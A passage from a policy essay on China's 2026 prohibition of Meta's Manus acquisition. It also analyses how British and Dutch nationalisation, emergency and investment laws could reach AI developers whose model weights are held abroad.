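Beijing opened an investigation into Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus in January. On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, prohibited the purchase in a one-line statement and told the parties to withdraw, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China blocks Meta's AI startup deal* (2026). Meta said the deal had complied with the law. It had already connected Manus to its own systems, and the startup's executives had joined its staff. By June Meta had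 cut its operational and data ties with Manus (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). In August Manus told users it was returning to independent operation and would delete some of the data created since the purchase, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

The commission gave no reasons, and Chinese law makes such a security decision final. Neither company could therefore sue to see the unclassified evidence and rebut it, as the Chinese-owned company Ralls did in 2014 after Washington ordered it to give up its wind farms. *China blocks Meta's acquisition of Chinese-founded AI startup Manus* (Liu, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Beijing had barred two of the founders from leaving the country during the investigation. Analysts warned that blocking the sale could lead Chinese founders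 to start their companies abroad from the start.

### A developer with its weights elsewhere

The British steel Acts would not cover an American developer that has offices in London and Amsterdam but keeps its model weights on servers in Virginia. Ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows regulations to requisition property with or without compensation, but only in an emergency, and the regulations lapse after 30 days. Parliament would more likely pass a law for AI like the steel Acts.

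A version of the 2025 Act would let ministers direct the London office. They could order a director there to keep a service running, or to hand over a copy of the weights if he had access to them, and threaten him with prison if he refused. But the American parent could cut off his access in minutes. Prosecuting the parent's own executives would be hard unless they came to Britain.

A version of the nationalisation Act would give ministers more power on paper. The steel bill covered property abroad and required the old owner to do whatever was needed to make the transfer effective under foreign law. If the London company owned the rights to the model, Parliament could transfer those rights to the state. An American judge would be unlikely to enforce that transfer against model files stored in Virginia, and the US government could forbid their export. Google DeepMind would be more exposed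 because its headquarters, managers and many of its researchers are in London. Its American parent, Alphabet, could still decide where to keep the weights.

The British investment law would matter only if somebody bought the developer or its technology. It covers foreign companies that operate in Britain or supply customers there, so ministers could in principle block the sale of an entire American developer to a Chinese buyer. In practice they could enforce the block mainly against the developer's British business.

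The Dutch minister would first have to argue that a model is a "good" whose availability is at risk. The Dutch Civil Code uses the word for property rights as well as physical things, which helps him, but the developer would argue that the 1952 Act is about supplies. If the minister won, he could stop the Amsterdam office from moving its intellectual property abroad, but this would not help if the weights were never in the Netherlands. The Enterprise Chamber could suspend the directors of the Dutch subsidiary but not those of its American parent.

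A European AI developer would be much easier to control. If its parent company were Dutch, the minister could freeze its intellectual property before anyone moved it, and the Enterprise Chamber could take away a foreign owner's voting rights. But anyone who had already copied the weights to another country could keep running them there, much as Nexperia's Chinese unit has kept operating without the head office.
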